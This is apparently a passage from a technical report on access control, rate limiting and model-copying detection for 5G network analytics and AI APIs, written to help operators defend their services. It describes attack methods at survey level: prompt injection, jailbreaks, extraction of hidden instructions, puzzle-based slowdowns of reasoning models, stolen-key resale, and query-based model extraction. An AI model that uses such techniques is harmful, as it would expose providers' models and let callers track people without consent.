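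Authentication did not prevent the attack because the caller was genuine. Y1 requires mutual TLS, in which the caller and the server verify each other's certificates before exchanging data. The attacker in this study is a malicious insider at an authorized company, or someone who has broken into that company's system. Either way, the certificate is valid and the caller receives only the analytics it is authorized to receive. The misuse happens later, on a different machine. The Y1 specification does not define detailed auditing of callers after they connect, but even an audit of the calls would have found only an ordinary subscription.

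The congestion service is less useful to a jammer because a forecast every 15 minutes cannot track traffic from second to second. It could still help an attacker choose the cell and hour in which jamming would affect the most people.

### Tracking a person

According to *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025), an authorized caller can obtain a single device's mobility and communication patterns from the NWDAF. A caller who requested a phone's location every hour for a week would learn where its owner sleeps, works and spends the evening, even though one answer may be harmless.

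The best-documented case of such tracking involves a location service, not a machine learning model. Until March 2019 the US operator AT&T sold access to its customers' locations to two companies called aggregators, which resold it. The US communications regulator, the FCC, fined AT&T $57 million. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), 88 companies had access, including the two aggregators.

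One of these companies, Securus, had approval to use locations for a service that handled collect calls from prison inmates. It also ran a lookup service for law enforcement, which AT&T had not reviewed. An officer entered a phone number, uploaded a document and ticked a box to certify that the document authorized the search. Securus then returned the location immediately, whatever the document was. A Missouri sheriff uploaded his health and car insurance policies and pages of training material. According to prosecutors, he made thousands of requests and located hundreds of people without legal authority. He pleaded guilty to fraud and identity theft in 2018.

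AT&T said it checked every day that each location request had a matching record of the customer's consent. But the sheriff's lookups arrived with consent records identical to those for the approved inmate calls, and AT&T conceded that it could not tell the two apart. Counting requests would not have exposed him either, because even 5,000 lookups are only about a tenth of what the honest customer in the congestion example sends in one day.

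The 5G procedures allow the same mistake. Under 3GPP's *5.5 Data Collection*, the NWDAF looks up a user's consent if local rules require it and the party requesting the data has not already checked. This avoids a duplicate lookup when the requester is one of the operator's own components. But an operator that skips the lookup because an outside company says it has checked would be relying on that company's honesty, as AT&T did.

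Stopping the misuse also took a long time. AT&T cut off Securus in May 2018, after *The New York Times* reported on the lookups, but did not end the whole program until 323 days after the article. The FCC said the four largest US carriers all kept their programs running without reasonable safeguards after learning of the problem. AT&T maintained that its safeguards and response were reasonable.

AT&T and Verizon challenged their fines and lost in the Supreme Court on 4 June 2026 (*No. 25-406*), in a ruling about procedure. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*, a law firm's summary, explains that the FCC could impose the fines without a jury partly because the agency's factual findings are not conclusive. The sheriff's guilty plea and AT&T's admissions are therefore stronger evidence of what happened than the court's decision.

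People can sometimes be tracked without a contract or a false document. *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* (2024) describes services that help phones find their position from nearby Wi-Fi equipment. A caller could submit the hardware address of any Wi-Fi access point and, if the database included it, receive its location. The answers were correct, but they could cause harm because callers could look up anyone's equipment repeatedly. An abusive former partner could keep submitting the hardware address of a victim's home router to learn where the victim had moved. The researchers used Apple's service to follow devices into and out of Ukraine and Russia.

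Even congestion levels might reveal a phone's location. Suppose a business customer can ask about a named phone or a named cell and receives one of four levels each time. The customer could compare the phone's levels over a day with those of 500 candidate cells. Five answers can form 4⁵ = 1,024 patterns, more than enough for each cell to have a different one. Real cells get busy and quiet at similar times, so the customer would need many more answers. The attack is theoretical, but it is a reason to require consent for any request that names a device, however vague the answer.

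### Stolen keys and resold access

Many AI services identify a paying customer by an API key, a secret string that the customer's software includes in each request. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in the customer's name. Customers sometimes expose their keys by accident, for example in code they publish.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to access services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. Some members wrote the tools, and others sold them to users at different prices and levels of service. The users generated prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

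In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, Schneier (2025) reports that buyers sent their requests to an intermediary server, which attached a compromised key and forwarded them to Microsoft. Buyers therefore did not have to handle a stolen key themselves. The group designed these requests to look legitimate, so what appeared to be a single customer could be many strangers.

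According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. It sued ten unidentified people that December and named four of them two months later. The complaint also describes apparently stolen keys for Google's cloud platform, so the problem affected more than one provider.

The scale is less certain. An anonymous message to Microsoft's lawyers described an intermediary server with more than 3,500 users and theft that might run to millions of dollars. But suspected members were writing to the lawyers to blame each other, and Microsoft did not confirm either figure.

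A service that charges by use bills the key's owner first, even for a thief's calls. Whether the owner gets the money back depends on the contract and on how quickly someone notices the theft. Microsoft did not say in its announcement who paid for Storm-2139's calls. At the assumed price of $1 per 1,000 calls, a thief who matched the honest congestion customer's traffic would add $1,440 to that customer's bill over 30 days.

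For a small operator, the bill might be the lesser problem. If the contract includes a quota, the thief's calls could use it up and leave the operator without forecasts. If the thief copies the model, the copying will appear in the provider's logs as the operator's doing.

A customer of a network analytics API could request a cell's congestion level once and sell the answer to 100 other companies, because the level is the same for everyone. Reselling AI-generated images requires at least one more call per sale, because each buyer wants something different. The analytics provider would see only one ordinary call. A contract can prohibit such resale, but the provider would have to find the resold data on the market to prove a breach.

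Criminal demand also differs between services. Language models have a criminal market, and *From Models to Services* cites a study that documented 212 malicious services built either on public APIs or on models without safeguards. Few people would pay for stolen congestion forecasts, but phone locations have buyers. The FCC describes reports that companies resold AT&T's location data within the bail bond industry, where a journalist paid a bounty hunter $300 to find a phone. An operator that offers both congestion forecasts and phone locations should expect thieves to want the credentials for location and mobility first.

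### Requests that cost too much to answer

An attacker can overload a service by sending many calls. It can also look for calls that need an unusual amount of computing to answer, which may do as much damage without exceeding a limit on the number of calls.

Habler and colleagues define resource exhaustion as making a model use more computing resources to produce an answer. In their example, a model that rates users' quality of experience becomes slower on the inputs an attacker targets. Some hardware saves time by skipping calculations where a neural network's internal values are zero. An attacker can search for inputs that make many of those values large at once, so the hardware can skip fewer calculations.

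If the attacker has a copy of the model, it can calculate which changes to an input will slow the model down most. Otherwise, it can send different inputs, time the answers and keep altering the inputs that take longest, or search on a surrogate model and send only the inputs it finds. These attacks should achieve little against the congestion model, which takes 20 numbers and does almost the same small amount of arithmetic whatever their values.

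Language models are far more exposed because the length of their answers varies. According to *From Models to Services*, attackers can craft prompts that make a model repeat itself or keep writing until it reaches its length limit. Another attack hides distracting puzzles in documents that a model will consult. The model works through the puzzles before answering, but its answer does not change. On two sets of test questions, this slowed models by factors of up to 18 and 46.

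An operator that runs question-answering assistants for business customers should take that attack seriously, because the attacker only has to get a document into the material the assistant reads. Providers usually charge for the text a model generates, including hidden reasoning, so the customer who owns the assistant pays for the extra text.

Analytics requests also differ in how much work they take because the NWDAF may have to gather its input data first. 3GPP's *6.2.1 General* requires it to find out which core components serve the device or group before it subscribes to their events. Under 3GPP's *6.2.2 Data Collection from NFs*, a request about a group may require data from several types of component, including those that handle registration, data sessions, subscriptions and policy.

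Suppose a customer requests an hour of mobility analytics for a group of 200 vehicles. Suppose also that the NWDAF looks up each vehicle separately, ten core components serve the group, and the network reports each vehicle's location every five minutes. In the table, a message and its reply count as one exchange.

| Work caused by one call | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| The customer's request and the answer | 1 |
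| Consent lookups, one per vehicle | 200 |
| Lookups to find which components serve each vehicle | 200 |
| Subscriptions to ten components | 10 |
| Location reports, 12 per vehicle | 2,400 |
| **Total** | **2,811** |

At $1 per 1,000 calls, the operator would earn a tenth of a cent for this work, the same as for a congestion prediction that needs only one exchange. If the customer made 100 such calls, each about a different group, it would cause 281,100 exchanges, almost six times as many as the honest congestion customer causes with 48,000 calls. A limit based only on the number of calls would count just 100.

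The real figures depend on how the operator built its network. The network might look up the whole group at once, or already be collecting the location reports for another purpose. 3GPP's *5A Data Collection Coordination and Delivery Functional Description* recommends linking each data source to only one coordinating component to avoid collecting the same data twice. A repeated request about the same 200 vehicles could then require little more work than the first exchange in the table.

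An attacker therefore has to keep naming new targets. A customer that may query any device in the country can do this for a long time, but one limited to its own 200 vehicles soon runs out. Limiting which devices a caller can query protects the network's capacity as well as its subscribers' privacy.

Phones can create extra work for the network without calling an API. Habler and colleagues describe a phone that has a good connection but alters its behavior so that the traffic-steering model rates the connection as poor. The network then analyzes the phone and moves it between cells, and many such phones could together create substantial extra work. In tests on stored data, the researchers misled the part of the system that rates connections, but they did not measure how much work this would cause in a running network.

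### Which attacks have worked on live services

*From Models to Services*, completed in November 2026, is the broadest account of which attacks work outside the laboratory. It covers 120 studies of language model services and groups the attacks into 25 classes. Researchers have demonstrated 22 of these classes on at least one service that real customers use.

Several classes in the table below are specific to language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its provider's rules. Prompt injection adds instructions that override those of the application's developer, sometimes by hiding them in a document or web page. A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-generated.

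| Target | Shown on production services | Shown only in laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its application | Recovering weights; imitating the model; extracting its hidden instructions; identifying the model | None |
| Users' data and training data | Extracting training data; inferring personal traits from text; reconstructing text from its numerical form; timing shared caches; reading packet lengths; exposure of data to the provider | Membership inference; leaking documents from a knowledge base |
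| The model's behavior | Three kinds of jailbreak; direct and indirect prompt injection; planting false documents; harmful fine-tuning; poisoned training data | None |
| Service, capacity and cost | Malicious model files; substituting a model or inflating usage; exhausting resources; slowing a model's reasoning | None |
| Tracing of outputs | None | Stealing or forging watermarks |

The table counts a class of attack as shown on production services if one representative study succeeded there, so other attacks in the same class may have worked only in a laboratory. For example, one method of keeping a model writing has not been tested on a production service, although another study in its class included such a test. The table also does not measure criminal use, since researchers carried out most of these demonstrations.

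The survey also leaves out much of what a network operator has to worry about. It excludes general cloud security, and none of its 25 classes covers stolen customer keys or the misuse of correct answers. The sheriff's lookups would not appear in it, even though they harmed people.

Many language model services store the processed beginning of a prompt so that they can answer later requests with the same beginning faster. In late 2024 researchers checked 17 commercial providers and detected such storage at eight. Seven of those shared it between customers, so one customer could learn from a fast response that another had sent similar text. A 5G core that reuses data for several callers might similarly reveal that someone else is already watching a particular cell or device. An operator can test for this by timing a request from one account and then the same request from another.

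Customers also do not always get the model they expect. In mid-2024, an audit of nine providers found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published model. Buyers of congestion forecasts can check them more simply, by waiting to see whether the cell becomes congested.

Only five of the 120 studies address attacks on capacity and cost, and none of the 50 defenses in the survey does. This gap reflects researchers' focus more than providers' practice, since ordinary usage limits already restrain some of these attacks.

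No incident involving a live network analytics model, in either an NWDAF or a RIC, appears to have been made public. Al Atiiq and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that attacks on the NWDAF's mobility models were "yet to be found", which they attributed to the NWDAF being new. The lack of known incidents is only mildly reassuring, because there is little evidence that many outsiders can call such models yet, and requests from callers who misuse correct answers can look as ordinary as the ones AT&T approved.

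## Deciding who may call the service

Access control combines authentication, which establishes who is calling, with authorization, which determines what that caller may ask for. The Missouri sheriff and the Y1 jammer both had valid credentials, so authorization is the harder part.

A provider of network analytics has to decide what a caller may request in six respects, in this order: the service, the type of analytics, the target, the area, the time range and the level of detail. For example, a delivery company might be allowed to request the congestion level for its own vans, but not to download models, see exact figures, or request analytics about mobility or other phones. Checking in this order lets the provider refuse most unauthorized requests before the network collects any data for them. In the 5G core, access tokens always cover the service and sometimes the type of analytics. The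 other four depend mostly on rules that each operator writes.

### A token for one request

Suppose the core component that manages data sessions wants congestion analytics from an NWDAF. The authorization runs as follows:

1. The NWDAF registers with the NRF and lists the services and types of analytics it offers. The session component registers too.
2. The session component connects to the NRF, and each side verifies the other's certificate.
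3. The component asks for a token for the NWDAF's analytics service.
4. The NRF checks whether this kind of component may use that service, and issues a token or refuses.
5. The component connects to the NWDAF, again with certificates on both sides, and sends its request with the token.
6. The NWDAF checks the token's signature and expiry time, and whether the token covers the service requested. If everything matches, it answers.

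The binding rules are in 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G system* (2026). Every core component must support mutual TLS and get a token from the Network Repository Function (NRF) before it requests analytics. An operator may choose not to use TLS if it protects the network by other means, so an assessor should ask whether TLS is switched on.

The tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the web's usual framework for granting programs limited access. 3GPP's *13.4 Authorization of NF service access* requires the variant in which a program obtains a token in its own name, with no user involved. The token is a short text record with a signature or a similar code that lets the NWDAF detect alterations. The token lists the NRF that issued it, its holder, the kind of component that may accept it, the permitted services and the expiry time.

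The permitted callers differ by service. 3GPP's *7 Nnwdaf Services Description* lists ten example kinds of caller for analytics, including the NEF and outside applications, but only other NWDAFs for the service that delivers trained models.

The NWDAF can verify a token by itself, so it doesn't have to contact the NRF for every call. But a token usually keeps working until it expires, even if the operator has withdrawn the permission behind it. If the congestion vendor issued one-hour tokens, a customer whose contract had just ended could make another 2,000 calls at an honest customer's rate. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to about 167, still far more than the 21 needed to copy the simplest version of the model.

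When the DCCF fetches data for another component, the NWDAF or other source must verify the final recipient as well as the DCCF. The recipient therefore gives the DCCF a signed statement of its identity, and the NRF issues a token that names both the recipient and the DCCF. The source compares the statement with the token before it releases any data. But an NRF from Release 16 or earlier leaves the recipient out of the token, and a source from Release 16 checks only the DCCF. An operator that runs a mixture of releases may wrongly believe it has this protection.

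A similar check applies when a second recipient requests data that the DCCF already collects. In a note to the procedure, 3GPP has the original source verify the second recipient's token before the DCCF shares the data. An operator that skips this check has to log the second recipient at the DCCF.

### When another operator asks

A home network can limit each roaming partner to certain types of analytics. The visited network's NWDAF requests a token from its own NRF and may specify the type of analytics, such as the mobility of a group of devices. That NRF forwards the request to the home network's NRF, which holds a list of the analytics each partner may receive. If the specified type is not on the visited network's list, the home NRF rejects the request before anyone accesses subscriber data. Otherwise it issues a token, which may list the permitted types.

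Naming the type in the token is optional. An operator can instead keep the list in the NWDAF that serves as its exchange point for roaming. In both designs, this NWDAF verifies the token and the requesting network's identity, and decides whether the analytics may leave the network. It then applies a policy for that partner, which may remove or blur details, or hide identities.

The rule makes the answering network responsible for limiting what it exposes, which is sensible because only that network knows what its data reveals. But 3GPP leaves the method to each operator, so an operator whose policy removed nothing would still be following the procedure. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) points out another problem, which is that if several networks process their data differently, a partner that combines the results may find them useless. Roaming agreements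 should therefore settle the format as well as the list of permitted analytics. An agreement might specify that locations are given by district rather than by cell.

### Retrieving a model

Downloading a model calls for stricter checks than requesting a prediction. According to the 2023 study TR 33.738, ordinary tokens grant access to a whole service or operation, so a component that stores many models cannot use them to determine which models a caller may download. The study also did not regard the model store, the ADRF, as fully trustworthy.

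In 3GPP's procedure, each NWDAF also registers a vendor ID, which names the company that supplied it. For each type of analytics, an NWDAF that trains models registers an interoperability indicator, which lists the vendors that may retrieve its models.

Suppose vendor A's training function, the MTLF, has a congestion model and allows vendors A and B to retrieve it. An NWDAF from vendor B asks the NRF for a token, giving its vendor ID and the analytics type. The NRF finds B on A's list and issues the token. It would refuse a token to an NWDAF from vendor C, which is not on the list.

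If B's component also trains models, the NRF also checks that the component's own list of permitted vendors is a subset of A's. If B shares its congestion models with C, which A has excluded, the NRF refuses the request because A's model could reach C through B.

B's component presents the token to the MTLF, which checks the token and selects a particular model. The MTLF then adds the component to the list of components allowed to have that model. If the model is in the ADRF, the MTLF updates the list there, and the ADRF accepts the change only from the MTLF that stored the model. A model stored there without a list is available only to the MTLF that stored it.

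B's component next gets a second token, for the ADRF. The ADRF verifies the token, checks that the component is on the model's list, and returns the file's address. The component then downloads and decrypts the file. 3GPP requires encrypted storage unless the MTLF and the ADRF are parts of one system, from one vendor and in one security domain of the operator. Where this requirement applies, someone who broke into the ADRF would find only encrypted files.

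This is a careful design, but parts of it depend on things outside the specification:

- The MTLF cannot verify a vendor ID and relies on the NRF. One of the study's proposals simply assumed that the NRF could do so, and left open how.
- 3GPP does not specify how vendors encrypt models or distribute the keys.
- The MTLF may send the file's address directly to the component. In that case the component skips the second token and the ADRF's check.
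- 3GPP also leaves the download itself to the implementer.

The last two points matter most together. If the address is an ordinary web link that never expires, anyone who obtains it might be able to download the file, and only the encryption would protect the model. One proposal in the study used single-use links, but the study's conclusions do not include them. An operator can still require such links from its suppliers, or have the file server check a token before every download.

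### What became binding

A 3GPP study only makes recommendations. The table compares the conclusions of the 2023 study with the January 2026 text of the security specification, TS 33.501.

| Subject | Conclusion of the study | Security specification |
|---|---|---|
| Roaming | The entry NWDAF limits what it exposes | Included, with the method left to the operator |
| Roaming tokens | They can name the analytics type | Included as an option |
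| Vendor checks | The NRF compares vendor IDs with the list for each analytics type | Included, along with the subset test |
| Individual models | The MTLF decides and the ADRF enforces the decision | Included, through the list of allowed components |
| Stored models | Encryption, except within one trusted system | Included, without key distribution |
| Misbehaving network functions | No binding work | No requirement resulted from the study |
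| Detection of cyberattacks | No binding work | No requirement resulted from the study |

Release 19 extends these rules to models for positioning phones. The Location Management Function can retrieve such a model under the same procedure as an NWDAF. Where consent rules apply, the operator needs the user's consent to train and monitor the model. The operator relies on the subscriber's existing privacy settings for location services when it uses the finished model to locate a phone.

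The other addition is vertical federated learning, in which an NWDAF and an outside application train a model together without sharing their raw data. Here the token can name the application as well as the analytics type, and the receiver checks both against the request. The NEF must not expose internal identifiers of core components outside the operator's network.

Release 20 is less settled. 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0*, a Release 20 version of the system architecture, keeps the ADRF's model service, so the retrieval checks remain relevant. Taksande and colleagues list four approved Release 20 studies on AI, covering the core network, media, management and applications. None belongs to 3GPP's security group, although that group may have started one since they compiled the list in 2025.

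### Callers outside the operator

The NEF authenticates outside applications, checks their requests and translates identifiers. An application specifies a van by its phone number or another external identifier, and the NEF converts this into the permanent identifier that the core uses.

When the NEF forwards the request, the NEF itself calls the NWDAF. The Release 19 procedure for joint training puts the outside application's name in the token, but 3GPP does not describe the same step for ordinary analytics requests, so the NWDAF may be unable to distinguish one business customer from another. If the NEF mistakenly lets a customer ask about any phone, the NWDAF has no basis for refusing the request. The operator should therefore test the NEF's rules with particular care and record each customer's identity in the NEF's logs.

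An operator with many outside customers needs a uniform way to register them, which 3GPP's Common API Framework (CAPIF) provides. A company's program first enrolls and receives credentials, then looks up the APIs available to it, and finally gets authorization to call one of them. Chraiti and Saimler describe a newer direction in CAPIF called resource-owner authorization, which requires authorization from the person whose data or connection is involved, not only from the company making the call.

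CAMARA's security profile applies a similar idea to the APIs that developers see. It builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming a user's identity, and offers several ways to get a token. In one, the operator recognizes the user's phone by its network connection. In another, the company's server gives the operator a phone number or internet address, and the operator deals with the user separately. A third produces a token that isn't tied to a user, which suits a request about a cell. Companies prove their identity by signing a short message with a private key, so they never send the operator a secret that someone could copy and reuse.

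When a request needs a user's permission, the company also declares a purpose, such as preventing fraud, and the operator checks whether the user has agreed to it. AT&T instead relied on consent records from its customers' systems. A CAMARA operator that lets companies use the third kind of token to ask about phones would repeat that mistake, because no user would be involved in the authorization. The operator also cannot see what a company does with an answer, so a company can declare one purpose and pursue another.

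### Whose consent counts

Inside the core, 3GPP has the operator store consent with the subscription. Each record covers one subscriber and one purpose, and shows whether the subscriber has agreed. A component that enforces consent must determine the purpose before it processes any data. If the purpose is unclear from the request, the component must query the sender and reject the request if it receives no answer. For analytics, this component is normally the NWDAF.

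Subscribers can withdraw consent, so these components also subscribe to notifications of changes to the consent record. After a withdrawal, they must refuse new requests and stop processing the data. Depending on the law and its own policy, the operator may delete data already collected, isolate it or keep it for a time. 3GPP does not specify how to recall analytics that an outside company has already received, so the operator's contract with that company has to cover their recall.

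Three features of these rules weaken the protection. The rules apply only where regional law or the operator's own policy requires consent. Recorded consent remains valid until someone withdraws it, even if it was given years ago. Consent is also recorded for the subscription rather than for the person using the device. The subscriber may consent on behalf of the people who use the devices, and 3GPP leaves the subscriber responsible for obtaining the authority to do so.

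In the delivery example, the company is the subscriber for the phones in its vans. It can agree to have them tracked, and the core will accept this even if the drivers don't know. The same applies to a parent or partner who pays for a family's phones. An operator that sells device analytics can reduce the risk by sending a notice to the phone when tracking begins and by asking business customers to show that they have informed their staff.

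### Applications in the radio network

Gajjar and colleagues describe how O-RAN controls access by xApps and rApps in a similar way. An operator admits an application only after checking that its software package is intact and tying its identifier to its credentials. An xApp gets a certificate signed by the operator and uses it for mutual TLS with the controller. It must also authenticate before using the controller's shared data store. The management platform that hosts rApps performs the equivalent checks for them.

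Two kinds of rules limit what data an application can access. Under role-based access control, the operator assigns each application a role with fixed permissions. For example, every application with the role "energy saving" might be able to read the load of every cell. Attribute-based access control also considers circumstances such as location and time, so a rule might let an energy-saving application read the load of cells only in the northern region and only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An attacker who took over that application would get about a third of the day's load data for one region, instead of all the load data for the whole network.

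Gajjar and colleagues list several ways in which these controls can fail:

- A signed package can contain malicious code. The signature proves who supplied it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless.
- The code can lie dormant during the admission checks and become active later. Most controllers do not monitor how applications behave once they are running.
- A role may be too generous. An application that only needs to read measurements might also have permission to change them, and could then mislead other applications.
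- Operators leave default passwords in place, and an audit of community-developed controller software found credentials written into the code.

They add that Y1 has not yet had the thorough security evaluations that some other O-RAN interfaces have had.

This part of their work reviews specifications and earlier reports, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. The breaches they cite, including the leak of almost 27 million user records at the Korean operator SK Telecom, did not involve O-RAN controllers. Roles that grant too many permissions are the easiest problem on the list for an operator to fix. It can spend a month logging which data each application reads, then remove the permissions that the application never used.

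### A policy for the congestion service

One of the small operator's business customers is the delivery company, which has 40 vans and works in an area covered by 120 of the operator's 500 cells. The operator could give it this policy, and refuse anything that the policy does not mention:

| Choice | What the delivery company may request |
|---|---|
| Service | Single analytics requests, with no subscriptions and no model retrieval |
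| Analytics type | Congestion |
| Target | A cell, or one of the phones installed in its 40 vans, if consent for route planning is on record |
| Area | The 120 cells in its delivery area |
| Time range | From now to 12 hours ahead, with no past data |
| Level of detail | One of four levels for each hour |

Suppose a dispatcher's program sends a valid token and requests a forecast of network congestion around a former driver's phone over the next two hours. The service and the analytics type are both permitted, so a provider that checked only the token would answer. The NEF also checks the third line and refuses the request because the number is not one of the 40, so the network never looks up the phone's location.

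The NEF should give the same refusal whether a phone number is unknown or the company is not permitted to ask about it. If it returned "unknown number" for some phones and "not permitted" for others, the company could find out which people were the operator's customers.

The area rule has a similar complication. The NEF can check a cell against the list immediately, but if the request is about a van, the network has to locate the van first. If the reply were "outside the area", the company would learn that the van had left it. A general reply of "no forecast available" reveals less, although a caller who knew the policy could still guess the reason.

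The time rule removes most of what a thief could collect at once. A week of past levels for all 500 cells would be 500 × 168 = 84,000 hourly values. Under the policy, a stolen credential gives access to only 120 × 12 = 1,440 values at a time. A thief could still build up a history by saving the forecasts every hour.

The vendor cannot write an equally strict policy for its own inference endpoint, because the small operator sends only 20 numbers, with no target, area or time range to check against a list. Through authorization, the vendor can control little more than who has an account, which model the account may use, and whether it receives four probabilities or one label.

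### When one address skips the check

In the best-known failure of API access control at a mobile operator, an attacker obtained personal information about roughly 9.5 million current and former customers of Australia's Optus in September 2022. The breach did not involve machine learning. The communications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, took Optus to the Federal Court in 2024.

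According to the regulator's court filing, a coding error in 2018 made the access controls on an API ineffective. Optus found and corrected the error on its main web address in 2021, but not on a second address that it no longer needed and had left connected to the internet. The regulator alleged that the attack required no advanced skills and proceeded by trial and error.

A congestion service could fail in the same way if an old test address still led to the model without applying the access policy, even if the policy was correct and the main address enforced it. The provider should list every address that leads to the service, including those it believes it has retired, and send each one four requests: one with no token, one with an expired token, one with a token for another service, and one with a valid token that names another customer's target. If any of these requests succeeds, the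 access control has failed. The provider should repeat the test after every software change, since the Optus error reportedly went unnoticed for about three years even on the main address.

### Threats that the rules leave out

3GPP's study considers only two ways a model could be stolen. A component could retrieve it without permission, or a compromised ADRF could leak the models it stores. Vendor lists, access decisions for each model and encryption all address these threats. The study does not consider a caller who is allowed to request predictions and uses them to train a surrogate model. That caller never asks for the original model, so the retrieval checks don't apply.

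The study examined components that misbehave after passing every check, for example by repeatedly trying to use forbidden services, using unusually large amounts of computing resources or sending floods of faulty messages. It acknowledged that earlier authentication is no reason to trust a component that has since been corrupted or misconfigured. Under two proposals, the NWDAF would have collected data about other components to look for such behavior, but 3GPP decided against binding work on the subject.

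It made the same decision about a broader proposal for detecting cyberattacks. According to the study's evaluation, the proposal came with no evidence of its precision or its rates of false alarms and missed attacks, and an administrator might respond to a false alarm by making the network less secure. Existing NWDAF analytics can already flag phones that behave abnormally, for example by appearing in unexpected places or using a service too often. But an operator has to choose its own signs of misuse by the components and companies that call the analytics service, and measure how often those signs are wrong.

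## Setting query limits and watching for copying

An account that passes every access check can still make enough calls to copy a model. Besides checking access, the provider can cap the number of calls and look for signs of copying in the calls it receives.

### How a rate limit works

Many API gateways enforce a rate limit with a token bucket. These tokens are only counters and have nothing to do with access tokens. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a second until it is full. Each call removes one token, and when the bucket is empty the gateway refuses the call or makes it wait. In t seconds a caller can spend at most the b tokens that were there at the start and the rt that arrived since:

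calls in time t ≤ b + rt.

Suppose the congestion vendor allows 5 calls a second with a burst of 10. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a caller can make

10 + 5 × 86,400 = 432,010 calls,

which is nine times what the honest customer needs. The limit stops one caller from swamping the servers but does little to protect the model. It also suits the honest customer badly. A customer that checks all 500 cells at once gets ten answers immediately and waits 98 seconds for the rest, or loses them if the gateway refuses excess calls and its software doesn't retry.

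A token bucket sized for honest use would allow a burst of 500 calls and gain 500 tokens every 15 minutes, or 0.556 a second. The whole batch can pass at once, but nobody can make more than 48,500 calls in a day. Over long periods, the refill rate limits total calls far more than the burst size does, so the provider can allow a large burst.

The table applies both buckets and a daily quota of 1,000 calls to the earlier estimates of how many calls it takes to copy the congestion model.

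| Model and answers | Calls needed | 5 a second, burst of 10 | Bucket fitted to honest use | Quota of 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exact probabilities | 21 | 2 seconds | At once | At once |
| Logistic, labels only | 620 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | First day |
| Network with 20 hidden units | 2,520 | 8 minutes | 1 hour | Third day |
| Network with two hidden layers of 256 units | 360,980 | 20 hours | 7.5 days | 361st day |

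The quota has the largest effect, but the honest customer would use it up after two of its 96 daily rounds. A patient attacker would wait for the next day's quota, as the researchers who copied DatumBox's classifier could under the same daily limit.

Two common mistakes loosen a limit unnoticed. If four gateway servers each count calls separately, a caller who spreads calls among them gets four times the limit. If a daily quota resets at midnight, a caller can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. Applying the quota to the past 24 hours avoids this.

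Some calls also require more work than others. The gateway can remove tokens in proportion to that work, so that the mobility request about 200 vehicles uses 2,811 tokens and a congestion prediction uses one.

### Which calls to count together

A quota per account is the easiest to enforce because every call carries a credential, but a caller with ten accounts gets ten allowances. A quota per organization adds up the calls from all of a company's accounts, but its effectiveness depends on how well the identity checks at registration link those accounts to the company.

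A quota per target suits analytics requests. It needs to limit both the calls about each target and the number of different targets a caller may name. For the honest customer, the limits would be 96 calls a day per cell and 500 cells. The vendor's inference endpoint has no targets to count, but the vendor could require a random label for each cell. It could then allow 500 labels and check that each cell's measurements change plausibly from one call to the next. An attacker without a network would have to invent a believable history for every cell, but a rival operator could send its own measurements.

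A quota per model version limits how many answers a caller can collect before the model changes. If the vendor retrained every week, the honest customer would make 336,000 calls to each version, slightly fewer than the table's estimate for the largest network. But old answers stay useful if the new version behaves much like the old one. A quota that resets with each release also gives an attacker a new allowance just as there is a new model to copy. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax was copying Anthropic's Claude models when a new one came out, and within 24 hours it redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. The provider should therefore also keep a running total of each caller's queries across versions.

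### A customer-data API at T-Mobile

The number of different targets can reveal misuse unrelated to models. In January 2023, T-Mobile US told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that someone had been taking customer data through a single API without authorization. The filing, quoted in The Record's *T-Mobile confirms another data breach affecting 37 million customer accounts*, dates the start to around 25 November 2022. T-Mobile noticed on 5 January, about 41 days later, and stopped it within a day.

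The number of accounts was about 37 million, according to the filing quoted in TipRanks' *T-Mobile says it may incur significant expenses over cyber incident*. The API could return names, billing addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and plan details, though many accounts did not include the full set. It gave no access to payment cards, passwords or government identity numbers.

If each call returned one account, the intruder made about 900,000 calls a day, or ten a second. The limit of 5 calls a second would still have let the intruder take 17.7 million accounts before T-Mobile noticed. A cap of 1,000 different customers a day would have held the total to 41,000. Some of an operator's own systems need to look up millions of customers, so the cap has to depend on what each caller does. An alarm on the number of different customers looked up could have gone off on the first day, even if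 nobody knew the intruder's purpose.

### What could distinguish a copier

A cap on calls cannot prevent copying through the congestion endpoint, because legitimate use already produces enough answers to copy the model. The vendor has to examine callers' queries for signs of copying.

If an API returns unrounded probabilities from a logistic model with 20 features, an attacker can solve for the parameters using any 21 rows that give independent equations. Ordinary rows from different cells and hours usually qualify, so even an honest customer receives enough to recover the model on its first morning. A simple comparison of rows would catch an attacker who changes one feature at a time, because those rows match in 19 of their 20 features and real measurements seldom do that outside idle cells, but it would miss an attacker who sends ordinary rows.

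An attacker copying a larger model gives the vendor more to observe. The vendor could divide three features, such as load, connected devices and signal quality, into ten ranges each and track which of the 1,000 combinations each caller's queries cover. A real network might cover 150 combinations in its first day and few new ones after that, while an attacker trying to learn the model's behavior everywhere might cover 800. Both figures are invented for illustration. The vendor has to choose a few features because ten ranges for all 20 would produce 10²⁰ combinations, and no caller would cover a noticeable share of them.

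An attacker can also copy only the part of the model that it needs. For example, a company that wants to sell forecasts for ordinary city cells has no reason to query the model about unusual cells, so its queries would cover a range of inputs similar to a customer's.

### Tests on the distances between queries

The best-known detector is PRADA, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues at Aalto University introduced in 2019. Applied to the congestion service, it would work as follows:

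1. A caller sends a row and the model labels it, say, "medium". The detector compares the row with the caller's earlier rows that received the same label.
2. It records the distance to the nearest one, for example the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features.
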